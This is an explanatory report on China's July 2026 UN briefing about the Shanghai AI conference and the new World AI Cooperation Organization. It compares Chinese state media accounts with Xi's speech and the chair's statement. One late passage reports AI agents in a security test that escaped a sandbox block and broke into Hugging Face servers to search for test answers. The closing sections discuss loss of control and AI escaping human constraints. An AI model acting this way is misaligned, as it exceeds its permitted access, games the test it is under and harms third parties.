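# China's July 2026 United Nations briefing on the Shanghai AI conference

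## What led up to the briefing

On 31 July 2026 in New York, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and international organizations on an AI conference that Shanghai had hosted two weeks earlier. According to China Daily (2026), Fu presented President Xi Jinping's ideas for governing AI worldwide and a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding treaty 29 countries had just signed. Fu called the UN the main channel for governing AI, but in the same session he invited every country to join WAICO, which is separate from the UN.

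### Fu Cong's office

A permanent representative is a government's ambassador at UN headquarters and heads its permanent mission, an office that works much like an embassy. The United Nations' *Manual of Protocol* traces the arrangement to a General Assembly resolution in which member states reasoned that permanent missions would maintain the necessary contact between governments and the Secretariat, the UN's own staff. A new representative presents credentials from the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, and then speaks for the government, following policy set in the capital.

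A mission to the UN can invite other delegations to its own events. China's mission organized the July briefing as one of these, inside UN headquarters. It was not a session of any UN body, and the governments attending had nothing to vote on.

Fu has held the post since April 2024. According to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials*, he has spent his career largely on arms control. He entered the diplomatic service in 1987, worked in the foreign ministry's arms control department from 1997 to 2004, and ran it from 2018 to 2022. Between those two periods he spent four years in Geneva, working mainly on disarmament. He also advised the head of the World Health Organization for six years, then coordinated the ministry's work on cyber affairs in 2013 and 2014. Before moving to New York, he was ambassador to the European Union in Brussels. He therefore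 came to AI with long experience negotiating over dangerous technologies and a good inside knowledge of international organizations.

### The yearly conference in Shanghai

The event Fu described is officially called the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The World AI Conference is both a trade fair, where companies show products and look for buyers, and an expert forum, where researchers and executives give lectures and speak on panels. The High-Level Meeting is a diplomatic session alongside the fair, where ministers and officials deliver national statements.

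National ministries and the city share the work of hosting. China's minister of science and technology chaired the 2025 High-Level Meeting, and a senior vice foreign minister and the mayor of Shanghai gave the opening remarks, according to *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, a web page from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Combining diplomacy with a display of Chinese firms' products suits the hosts, because even governments that come mainly to buy technology hear China's case on how the world should regulate it, and delegations that come for the diplomacy also see the products.

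China has used the conference to publish its main AI proposals since 2025. The first of them is older, and Xi announced it elsewhere.

### From the 2023 Initiative to the proposal of WAICO

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in a speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded the occasion in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and released the full text two days later. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) sets out principles in eleven recommendations. Several would raise few objections: developers should keep AI under human control, test systems according to the risk they pose, protect personal data and avoid discrimination. More pointedly, the text says that every state, whatever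 its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the disruption of supply chains through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text does not mention the United States, but the complaint fits the restrictions that American governments have led on China's access to advanced technology.

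In the last recommendation, the most relevant to what followed, China asked for a larger voice for developing countries in governing AI and for help to close the gap between them and richer states. It also supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on establishing an international institution to govern AI. Five days after Xi's speech, Fu's predecessor in New York forwarded the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). China repeated this sequence in 2026, when Xi spoke at a Chinese event and the ambassador then took the message to the UN.

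Chinese officials usually call developing countries the Global South, a political term with no agreed membership list that mostly covers states in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Vice Foreign Minister Miao Deyu called China a "natural member" of the group in Xinhua's *China calls for enhanced Global South voice, representation* (2026). The claim is convenient for China, one of the two leading AI powers, because it lets Chinese diplomats offer help to developing countries while presenting China as one of them.

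Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, proposed a world AI cooperation organization on 26 July 2025, almost two years after the Initiative. He made the proposal when he opened that year's Shanghai conference, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Reuters (2025) reported that Li argued AI governance was fragmented and countries needed to coordinate to reach a globally recognized framework.

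Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu gave more details that afternoon. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), he set three goals for the future body. The first was to promote practical cooperation by matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it. The second was to help the Global South close the "AI divide", in part by carrying out a General Assembly resolution that China had sponsored in 2024. The third was to bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together and gradually form a broadly agreed framework for governing AI. Ma said that China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters, and that the organization would complement the UN, which would remain the main channel.

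In 2023, China had supported talks inside the UN on an institution to govern AI, but now it proposed to convene an organization itself, probably in China, with "cooperation" in the name where the 2023 text had "govern". The two positions do not contradict each other, since the Initiative never ruled out a separate body and Ma's third goal still included rules and standards. But the change meant that Chinese diplomats in New York had to explain how a new organization in Shanghai would support the UN and not compete with it.

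On the day of Li's speech, the conference also published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released in full. Its 13 points are closer to a work program than the Initiative was, and cover infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety, and public authorities' use of AI. The plan has a good deal on compute, the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models. China wanted countries to build more of it, agree on common standards for it, and help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". On safety, the plan proposes regular risk assessment, a system for testing models, and sharing information about threats.

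Two points of the plan are directly relevant to the briefing a year later. Under the eleventh, governments should treat the UN as the main channel and support two UN mechanisms that were then still being set up: a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The twelfth concerns capacity-building, which means helping a country develop, use and regulate AI itself. Its examples are joint laboratories, training programs, shared infrastructure, jointly built datasets, and platforms through which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments. Capacity-building provides more than the purchase of a product such as a chatbot subscription, because a country with trained engineers, local-language data and access to compute can adapt a model to its own needs or judge whether a foreign one is safe.

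The plan has no budget or deadlines and assigns no tasks to particular governments. Its verbs are mostly "promote", "support" and "explore". Ma thanked other countries for contributing to its adoption, but the plan does not legally bind them or China.

Xi spoke about the proposed organization a few months later, on 1 November 2025, at a summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025) described these as his first comments on the idea and reported him as saying that the organization could set governance rules and boost cooperation. In its summary of the meeting, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2025), China's foreign ministry wrote only that China had proposed WAICO to provide the world with "public goods on AI", and linked it to better AI skills and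 a narrower digital divide. The public record thus left open whether WAICO would mainly make rules or mainly provide help.

### The summer of 2026

China's government announced the next steps on 17 June 2026, at a Beijing press conference on a government white paper about reforming global governance in general. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up preparations for WAICO and that all parties were welcome to join, as China Daily reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the state planning agency, announced the July conference and promised that China would explore cooperation on regulating AI and work with others against safety risks, according to *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026).

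Wang complained that day that emerging markets have too little representation at the UN, according to The Straits Times' *China calls for more Global South voices to be heard at UN* (2026). Miao added that China would seek to have more UN agencies and international organizations put their headquarters in developing countries. An AI organization based in Shanghai fits that wider diplomatic aim, at least if one accepts China's description of itself as part of the Global South.

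On 7 July, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, said the theme of the conference was "AI Partnership for a Brighter Future". According to the ministry's summary, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), Sun presented the event as a continuation of the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan.

On 16 July, the day before the conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty establishing WAICO, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) called the signatories founding members. A signature does not usually bind a country to a treaty. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, explains the common case, in which a treaty requires ratification. By signing, a government shows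 that it is willing to continue the process and accepts a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound later, when it formally ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament.

Even ratification may have no immediate effect. South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation defines entry into force as the moment a treaty becomes legally binding on its parties. For a treaty among many states, that moment usually depends on a minimum number of ratifications. Under *Article 36* of the UN Watercourses Convention, a typical case, the convention took effect on the ninetieth day after the last of the required states had deposited its papers. A count of first-day signatures therefore measures political support but is little help in predicting when an organization will be able to act.

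Xi opened the conference on 17 July with a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of AI governance. It was the first time he had attended in person (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). The premier had opened the previous year's conference. Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand also attended.

By then, the United States and China were competing over AI while preparing to hold talks about it. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) described American-led restrictions on China's access to advanced technology and a US-led supply-chain partnership, Pax Silica, with countries such as Japan, India and the United Kingdom. It also reported that, after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese companies were winning users abroad with open-weight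 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The startup Moonshot released a very large one, Kimi K3, to coincide with the conference. American politicians and companies accused Chinese developers of illicitly extracting technology from US models, and China's government called the charge groundless.

By the hosts' figures the conference was large. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) gives the main ones:

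| The 2026 Shanghai conference | Hosts' figure |
|---|---|
| Dates | 17–20 July |
| Countries and international organizations with official representatives | 102 |
| Countries and international organizations at the High-Level Meeting | about 80 |
| Experts | 1,568, of whom 432 were foreign speakers |
| Forums | nearly 160 |
| Companies | more than 1,100 |
| Investment in 32 AI projects in Shanghai | more than 40.9 billion yuan ($6.05 billion) |
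| Intended purchases | about 20.36 billion yuan |

The attendance figures combine countries and international organizations, so it is unclear how many governments attended. In 2025, WIPO counted more than 40 countries and organizations at the High-Level Meeting, and by that measure the diplomatic part of the event roughly doubled in a year. The commercial totals call for more caution because they include intended purchases, which may not become sales.

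Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin spoke at the High-Level Meeting on 18 July, according to the foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). China then issued a chair's statement, a summary of the participants' views that the host writes after consulting them. Two days later, ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the statement fully reflected international consensus, according to Xinhua's *外交部介绍2026世界人工智能大会成果和亮点* (2026). Lin's description was strong for a text that the participating governments had neither negotiated line by line nor signed.

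## What was said at the briefing on 31 July 2026

Fu presented the conference to diplomats in New York eleven days after Lin Jian said that the chair's statement fully reflected international consensus. Several diplomats responded, mostly with praise and occasionally with requests. Almost all the evidence about the exchange comes from Chinese state media. The fullest account is an English article in China Daily, which belongs to the Communist Party's publicity department. Xinhua, the state news agency, issued a much shorter readout, or official summary, in Chinese.

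### Format and audience

Both outlets reported that more than 70 countries and international organizations attended, but neither published a list. Even if all of them were governments, they would make up well under half of the UN's 193 member states. The turnout was close to the 80 or so at the High-Level Meeting in Shanghai, but it is weaker evidence of interest, because sending a delegation to Shanghai takes money and several days, while governments already have diplomats in New York who can spare an hour.

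China's mission also had experience with such events. On 5 May, Fu and his Zambian counterpart, Chola Milambo, chaired a meeting at UN headquarters of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of member states that promotes the subject. More than 120 representatives attended, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026), and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, gave a speech. Gill and a Zambian diplomat also spoke on 31 July, and this overlap is relevant when weighing the speakers' compliments.

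Such a briefing helps its host in modest ways. Diplomats report to their capitals, so the host's account reaches ministries that sent nobody to Shanghai. The ambassador can invite many governments at once and learn early what they might object to. Friendly delegations make statements, which state media can quote as evidence of international support.

Nothing said at the briefing has legal effect. The participants could not amend the WAICO agreement or commit the UN to working with the new body. There is little evidence of what was said, partly because the UN does not keep the kind of official meeting records for a mission's own events that it keeps for the General Assembly and the Security Council.

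### Fu's case

According to China Daily, Fu began by saying that the Shanghai conference was a place for dialogue and exchange and also helped innovation resources move around the world. The newspaper did not report what he meant by innovation resources, but he probably meant models, data, skilled people and chips. Coming from China's ambassador, the phrase can be read as a criticism of the American-led technology restrictions on his country. More important, Fu said, the conference had taken up "the defining issue of our times", how to make AI benefit all humanity.

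He then summarized Xi's opening speech as four observations: countries should pursue development driven by innovation, keep AI secure and under human control, promote mutual learning among civilizations, and improve global governance. Mutual learning among civilizations, a stock theme of Chinese diplomacy, means that countries with different cultures and political systems should borrow from each other without any one of them setting the model for the rest. Fu did not devise the four-part outline. A reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV had already asked about Xi's "four observations" on the day of the speech, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

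Fu's description of WAICO followed Xi's just as closely. In Shanghai, Xi had presented the new organization as China's answer to a call from the Global South and a way to unite countries around AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In New York, Fu called it "China's concrete response to the aspirations of the Global South" and a step toward bringing countries together.

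That description is only partly fair. Developing countries do want help with AI, as two of their diplomats said at the briefing, but that doesn't mean they wanted a new organization in Shanghai. On the public record, China proposed the body in 2025 and other governments then signed up, so calling it a "response" credits them with a larger role in its origin than the evidence supports.

Fu stressed that all countries were welcome to take part. He addressed the concern that a separate organization would draw work away from the UN by saying that WAICO would complement and reinforce the UN's work. He said it would concentrate on capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications. This list is mainly about providing help, and it is softer than the one Ma Zhaoxu gave in 2025, when one of three stated goals was to bring national rules and technical standards closer together.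 Policy dialogue could include that goal, but it would not commit countries to common rules.

Fu said China regarded the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI. China had already written this position into the 2025 Action Plan, and its ambassador to the UN organizations in Vienna, Li Song, repeated it at an energy and climate forum in April, as Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reported. The phrase leaves room for other channels, so a government could use it in good faith while moving some of the practical work elsewhere. Fu added that China stood ready for "policy coordination, institutional cooperation and practical collaboration" with the UN. Neither report mentions a draft agreement, a joint program or a date.

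China Daily reported only one question to Fu, which was about regulation, and did not say who asked it. Fu answered that governments had to strike a balance, because too much regulation would "stifle innovation" but unregulated companies could expose societies to the dangers inherent in AI. The same balance had been a leading theme in Shanghai, according to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). Hardly any government would disagree with that aim. On the published evidence, Fu did not address the harder questions of which systems need testing before release, who should test them and what happens to a developer whose system fails.

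### The replies

In his reply, Gill praised the conference while guarding the UN's position. He called the Shanghai event "qualitatively different" and "a significant step forward" in making AI capacity-building an international priority. He had some basis for comparison, because he had been in Shanghai during the previous year's conference and visited Fudan University, as Zhou (2025) reported in *UN officials visit Fudan University to promote AI cooperation*. Between the two conferences, China had moved from a proposal to a signed treaty.

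The UN had also increased its presence at the conference. António Guterres led a delegation in 2026 that included Alexander De Croo, head of the UN's development agency, who spent three days in Shanghai, according to UNDP (2026). Because Guterres had just attended, his envoy was unlikely to call the conference unimportant.

Gill was more careful about institutions. He said that Guterres was focused on AI capacity, safety and sustainability, that different initiatives should complement one another, and that the UN should keep a central role. In the question-and-answer session he added, "I think the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance." The remark was polite and agreed with what Fu had said about the main channel, but it also suggested that the UN might lose that role.

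The word "inclusive" also points to the UN's clearest advantage over WAICO: nearly every country already belongs to the UN. Guterres had made a similar argument in Shanghai, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, which describes the organization's origin but gives little indication of how good it will be.

Moses Jeres, a counselor who handles cyber and digital affairs at Zambia's mission, said compute is the binding constraint for most African countries. If he is right, a country that trains more engineers or downloads better models will gain little until it can also get time on suitable chips. He listed computing infrastructure first among the things these countries lack, followed by good data and comparable standards. He did not see ambition or talent as the obstacle.

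Jeres concluded that the undertakings given in Shanghai on computing and standards were "of real consequence". Jeres was praising promises, and also signalling to China which promise Zambia would be watching. The request is awkward for China to meet. Chinese companies can release an open-weight model worldwide at little extra cost per user, but chips used in one country are not available in another, and China's own access to the most advanced chips is restricted.

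Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, made the most favorable reported remarks about WAICO. He called its establishment timely and significant, and said it offered countries, especially in the Global South, a platform to strengthen their capacities. Pakistan had a stake in WAICO. Its foreign minister had signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July and said the country was honored to be a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets Pakistani FM* (2026).

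Ahmad said that developing countries need more than access to finished AI products. He said they also need data, computing capacity, models, tools and technical support so that they can develop and adapt AI themselves. That is a demanding standard for China's offers. A Chinese company that sells a ready-made service to a ministry in Islamabad, for example, would not meet it. Ahmad nevertheless said that the outcomes of the Shanghai meetings provided "a clear and action-oriented framework" for progress.

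Representatives from other countries in Asia, Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean also spoke, though China Daily did not name them. According to its summary, they welcomed WAICO and called for the other Shanghai initiatives to become practical support for developing countries. Their remarks were probably both praise and a reminder that the support had yet to arrive.

Song Haitao, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence on the technology, shared his impressions of attending the Shanghai conference. Xinhua did not report what they were.

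### Four observations and five topics

China Daily and Xinhua summarized Fu's presentation differently. China Daily's English article gives four observations, while Xinhua's Chinese readout lists five topics from Xi's speech: the system of global AI governance, the idea that AI should be people-centered and a force for good, helping the Global South narrow the AI divide, the founding of WAICO, and support for the UN's work on governing AI. Only global governance appears explicitly in both lists.

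The four observations and Xinhua's five-item list do not contradict each other. The four observations are the official outline of the speech, while Xinhua's list mixes principles with announcements and ends in a Chinese word meaning "and so on", so five was not a formal count. The people-centered language is also authentic. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin attributed it to Xi's speech at the High-Level Meeting on 18 July.

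Xinhua's list omits security and human control, which is one of Xi's four observations in the English version. "People-centered" and "for good" describe what AI should be for, but a system could fit both descriptions and still escape its operators' control. Someone who read only the Chinese text would learn about development, fairness and institutions, but almost nothing about danger.

Other Chinese outlets add little. CCTV News carried almost the same text as Xinhua, word for word. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, opened with the same sentences under the byline of a correspondent in Washington. The Japanese version, People's Daily Online's *中国が国連で世界AI大会・AIグローバルガバナンスハイレベル会合のブリーフィングを開催* (2026), credits Xinhua and cuts its text further. The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to the number of witnesses. There are in effect two accounts, and the outlets selected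 as follows:

| Matter | China Daily (English) | Xinhua (Chinese) | People's Daily Online (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, as Fu summarized it | Four observations | Five topics | The same five topics |
| Security and human control | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Gill on the conference | "Qualitatively different" | A milestone | Absent |
| Gill on institutions | The UN should remain the "inclusive home" | Hopes WAICO will work closely with the UN | Absent |
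| Song Haitao | Absent | Named, without his remarks | Absent |
| Jeres and Ahmad | Quoted | Absent | Absent |
| Questions and answers | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Other delegations | Welcomed WAICO, asked for practical support | Praised Xi's proposals, welcomed WAICO | As in Xinhua |

Xinhua's treatment of Gill is the clearest example of its selective reporting. It reported that he hoped WAICO would connect and cooperate closely with the UN, and that he called the conference a milestone, the word Xi had used for WAICO two weeks before. Gill may well have said all of this, but Xinhua left out his view that the UN should remain the home of AI governance, so its readers saw only a UN envoy looking forward to working with China's organization. A Chinese state newspaper did print that view in English for foreign readers, so state media did not suppress everything inconvenient.

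### Gaps in the record

No transcript of the session, text of Fu's speech or independent news report appears to be public. China's mission sometimes publishes such texts, and it released Fu's *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026) on the day of the Group of Friends meeting in May. There may be no text for July simply because he spoke from notes. Any UN footage of the session would be better evidence than either article, since it would show the order of speakers and the full questions. It is unclear from the articles whether Jeres and Ahmad read prepared statements or spoke during the questions.

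The larger problem is Xinhua's report that "all parties" congratulated China on the conference, thought highly of Xi's proposals and welcomed WAICO. Taken literally, this covers all of the 70-odd delegations, including those that only listened, but it more plausibly describes the delegations that spoke, or the friendlier among them. Without a list of participants, nobody outside the room can say whether the United States, Japan or India sent anyone, or which European governments spoke. Chinese state media would have had little reason to report a skeptical question from one of them, though most foreign editors would have considered it news.

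Both outlets gave an outdated number of signatories, 29, which was the count from 16 July. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Dominica signed the WAICO agreement on 30 July and seven more governments signed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 37. China is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer, so those seven had almost certainly signed before Fu spoke. By repeating the official figure, as state media often do, the outlets made China's position look weaker than it was.

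The reported remarks by Jeres, of Zambia, express need and approval, with no reservations. On 17 August, Whitehead (2026), in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*, reported that Zambia and China had opened talks on AI infrastructure, skills and locally tailored applications, and that senior Zambian officials had attached conditions about sovereignty. Zambia may not have raised sovereignty in New York because a public event hosted by a partner is an awkward place to bargain, or Jeres may have raised it and the reporters left it out.

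## The positions Fu presented, compared with the original texts

The four observations that Fu gave diplomats in New York come from Xi's opening speech of 17 July. In the official English text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), each one is a paragraph of requests to governments. China developed the same ideas in the 15 points of the chair's statement, whose English text appears in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). According to published accounts, Fu kept all four headings but little of the detail. Xi's warning about losing control of AI and his complaint about countries that invoke national security too freely are both important, and both are missing from these accounts. Either Fu or the reporters may have left them out.

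Some of the trimming happened before Fu spoke. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the same-day summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the complaint about national security but omits the phrase "loss of control" and Xi's warning that AI should not erode cultural diversity. On 18 July, according to the ministry, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin shortened the four observations to four principles of a few words each. An ambassador who prepared from these summaries would not have seen Xi's warning about cultural diversity.

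| Xi's observation | Related points of the chair's statement | Missing from the published accounts of Fu's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Open, innovation-driven development | 1–6: innovation, applications, open source, data, energy, jobs | Plans for upgrading old industries and preparing new ones |
| AI that is secure and under human control | 7–10: regulation, frontier models, agents, criminal misuse | "Loss of control"; the complaint about national security |
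| Mutual learning between civilizations | 15: cultural diversity | The warning against eroding that diversity |
| Better global governance | 11–14: the UN, trade, capacity-building, standards | The call for a global framework "at an early date" |

### Open, innovation-driven development

In the first observation, Xi asked governments to encourage open source and sharing, help industry use AI, and modernize existing industries while planning for future ones, all goals that almost any government with an industrial policy could agree with.

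The chair's statement is more specific. In it, China called for innovation led by companies and driven by markets, and for a "token economy" built on large language models. Providers measure and bill the use of these models in tokens, which are small pieces of text, so in a token economy businesses would buy AI much as they buy electricity. China also wanted property rights in data, and large computing clusters in regions rich in renewable energy. It said governments should assess how AI affects employment and protect workers' rights and dignity.

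On open source, China added conditions that Xi had not mentioned. It said countries should encourage open source "in a responsible manner", respect companies' independent choices and protect intellectual property. A Chinese developer could therefore keep its next model closed without contradicting the statement.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a Stanford forum on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave two reasons why that might happen. Frontier models are expensive to train, which makes selling access more tempting, and the risks of releasing them openly grow as they become more powerful. Schaefer nevertheless read the speech as a sign that China was not ready to abandon open source, because its free models give it a chance to make other countries depend on its technology.

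According to Xinhua, Fu kept this theme and said that China would uphold open source and openness, but the readout contains none of the conditions. Those conditions matter to a government considering building public services on a Chinese model, because China has not promised that the next version will also be open.

### "People-centered" and "AI for good"

Xi introduced the four observations by asking all countries to take a people-centered approach and to develop AI "for the positive and for good". The bilingual edition of Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) in the newsletter Sinocism translates the same Chinese words as "putting people first" and pursuing what is "uplifting and good". The second phrase expresses a moral direction for the whole technology, which is broader than the usual English meaning of "AI for good",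 a term that suggests projects in health care or poverty relief.

As policy terms, both commit a government to very little. A government that endorses them accepts that AI should serve human welfare, and would find it awkward to defend a system openly designed to hurt people, but it takes on no duty to test anything or compensate anyone. The passage on workers in the chair's statement probably comes closest to a concrete obligation, and it too leaves the means to each country.

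The terms also don't specify which people AI should be centered on or who decides what is good for them. If a city installs facial recognition cameras and street crime falls, governments can disagree about whether the system is people-centered, depending on whether they put public order or privacy first.

Chinese writers acknowledge this difference. In November, the Communist Party's main theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay (Qing, 2026) contrasted the United States and Europe, which start from individual rights, with developing countries, which it said combine individual and public interests and give more weight to fair development. That is a sweeping claim about more than a hundred countries, but Qing sensibly concluded from it that governments agree on "people-centered"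 and "for good" as broad ethical aims and still lack a basis for recognizing one another's rules on auditing algorithms, moving data across borders or classifying risks.

### What China means by security and control

Xi's second observation is the most demanding of the four. He said governments should create laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early-warning systems and emergency response, and that they should prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end of the speech, outside the four observations, he added that governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

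Translation makes the passage harder to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both security against attackers and safety from accidents. The official English text includes the question of how to ensure "security" once algorithms take part in decisions, while the Sinocism version uses "safety". "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati, head of the science and technology program at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials use it to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. A "secure and controllable" chatbot could be one that hackers cannot hijack, one that does what its operators intend, or one that avoids topics the party dislikes.

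"Loss of control" is narrower, and Arcesati understands it as the risk that AI systems themselves go wrong. Xi had given a warning in January at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, but it was about future technologies in general. According to Arcesati, the public speech in Shanghai was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

Xi also told governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, without defining either. Arcesati thought the distinction might signal concern about safety flaws in model design. The chair's statement gives some support to that reading. In the passage on AI agents, China called for better "endogenous security capacity" and for action on risks "derived from their application". A week after the speech, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026), a commentary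 on Qiushi's website, repeated this passage in Chinese with the same two adjectives Xi had used for the risks. On this reading, inherent risks come from the system itself, such as a model pursuing its task by forbidden means, and secondary risks come from how people use it and from its effects on society.

### Frontier models, infrastructure and agents

Four points in the chair's statement are about safety. In the seventh point, China mostly repeated Xi's second observation but also proposed "tiered and category-based management", meaning stricter rules for riskier systems. This is a little more specific than Fu's reported answer about balancing innovation and regulation, although the statement does not list the tiers.

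The eighth point concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time. China warned that advances in them could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transportation. It asked the world's leading AI companies to do research prudently, fit their models with guardrails, deploy them safely and guard against systemic risks. Those companies include both American and Chinese developers. China did not propose that any government or international body check whether the companies comply.

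The ninth point is that AI agents need defined decision-making authority, limits on their behavior, and ways to trace what they have done. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as running programs or making purchases. In the tenth, China raised the threat from terrorists, extremists and organized criminals, and asked for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale". This is the most ambitious of the safety proposals because it would require governments to warn and help one another during an incident, but the statement doesn't make anyone responsible for it.

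An incident made public the same month shows how hard it would be to satisfy the ninth point. In mid-July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Zhong, who drew on OpenAI's disclosure, researchers were testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. They had loosened the safety restrictions to measure the upper limit of the models' ability, but still blocked direct internet access. The agents used a vulnerability to get around the block, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

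These agents crossed a behavioral boundary that already existed, so a rule requiring clearly defined boundaries would not have stopped them. Tracing might have exposed the attack sooner, but preventing it depended on the security of the test environment and on how the models behaved. Zhong also recognized this difficulty, writing that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a path its designers never imagined, so checking each statement it makes will not guarantee a safe result.

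Zhong then used the case to criticize the United States, blaming a market-led policy that pays too little attention to safety. He also faulted the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation. Together, these criticisms favor China by making its approach look like a sensible middle course. But Chinese AI agents pose the same kind of danger. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, described growing concern about them and argued that China and the United States should slow the race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information.

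### How far this matches the concerns of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers worry particularly about alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system could be very capable and still work against the people in charge of it. Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders share this concern. She thought an essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before Xi's speech suggested a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgment and power in a society full of AI. Western debates, by contrast, focus on the threat to human existence from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

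The two concerns call for different policies. People could hand so many decisions to obedient machines that they forget how to decide for themselves. Perfect alignment would not prevent this, but schools and limits on automated decisions might. A system that resists correction is a problem for laboratories and whoever has the authority to stop a release.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift in China's position. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list with other subjects. Xi emphasized it in Shanghai and, a few days earlier, at a national science and technology conference. Lu argues that officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while Chinese models lagged, but that now these models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it understands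 the risks. Lu also mentioned an appeal from the previous year in which more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state urged the UN to set binding limits on AI development.

Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. The explanation accounts well for the timing of the change, but a government can adopt the language of safety to win customers and still impose only what Lu called "modest requirements" on the models. Arcesati proposed testing this by watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

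More evidence of official concern appeared in the autumn. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at the American developer Anthropic were warning about. According to Thorbecke, China also released a safety framework warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. That warning is closer to alignment researchers' worries than anything in Xi's speech.

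### The November essay in Qiushi

Qing's article in the party journal on 16 November went further. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems help build better AI systems, so that progress feeds on itself. Qing wrote that during this process AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival, which is the central fear of alignment research.

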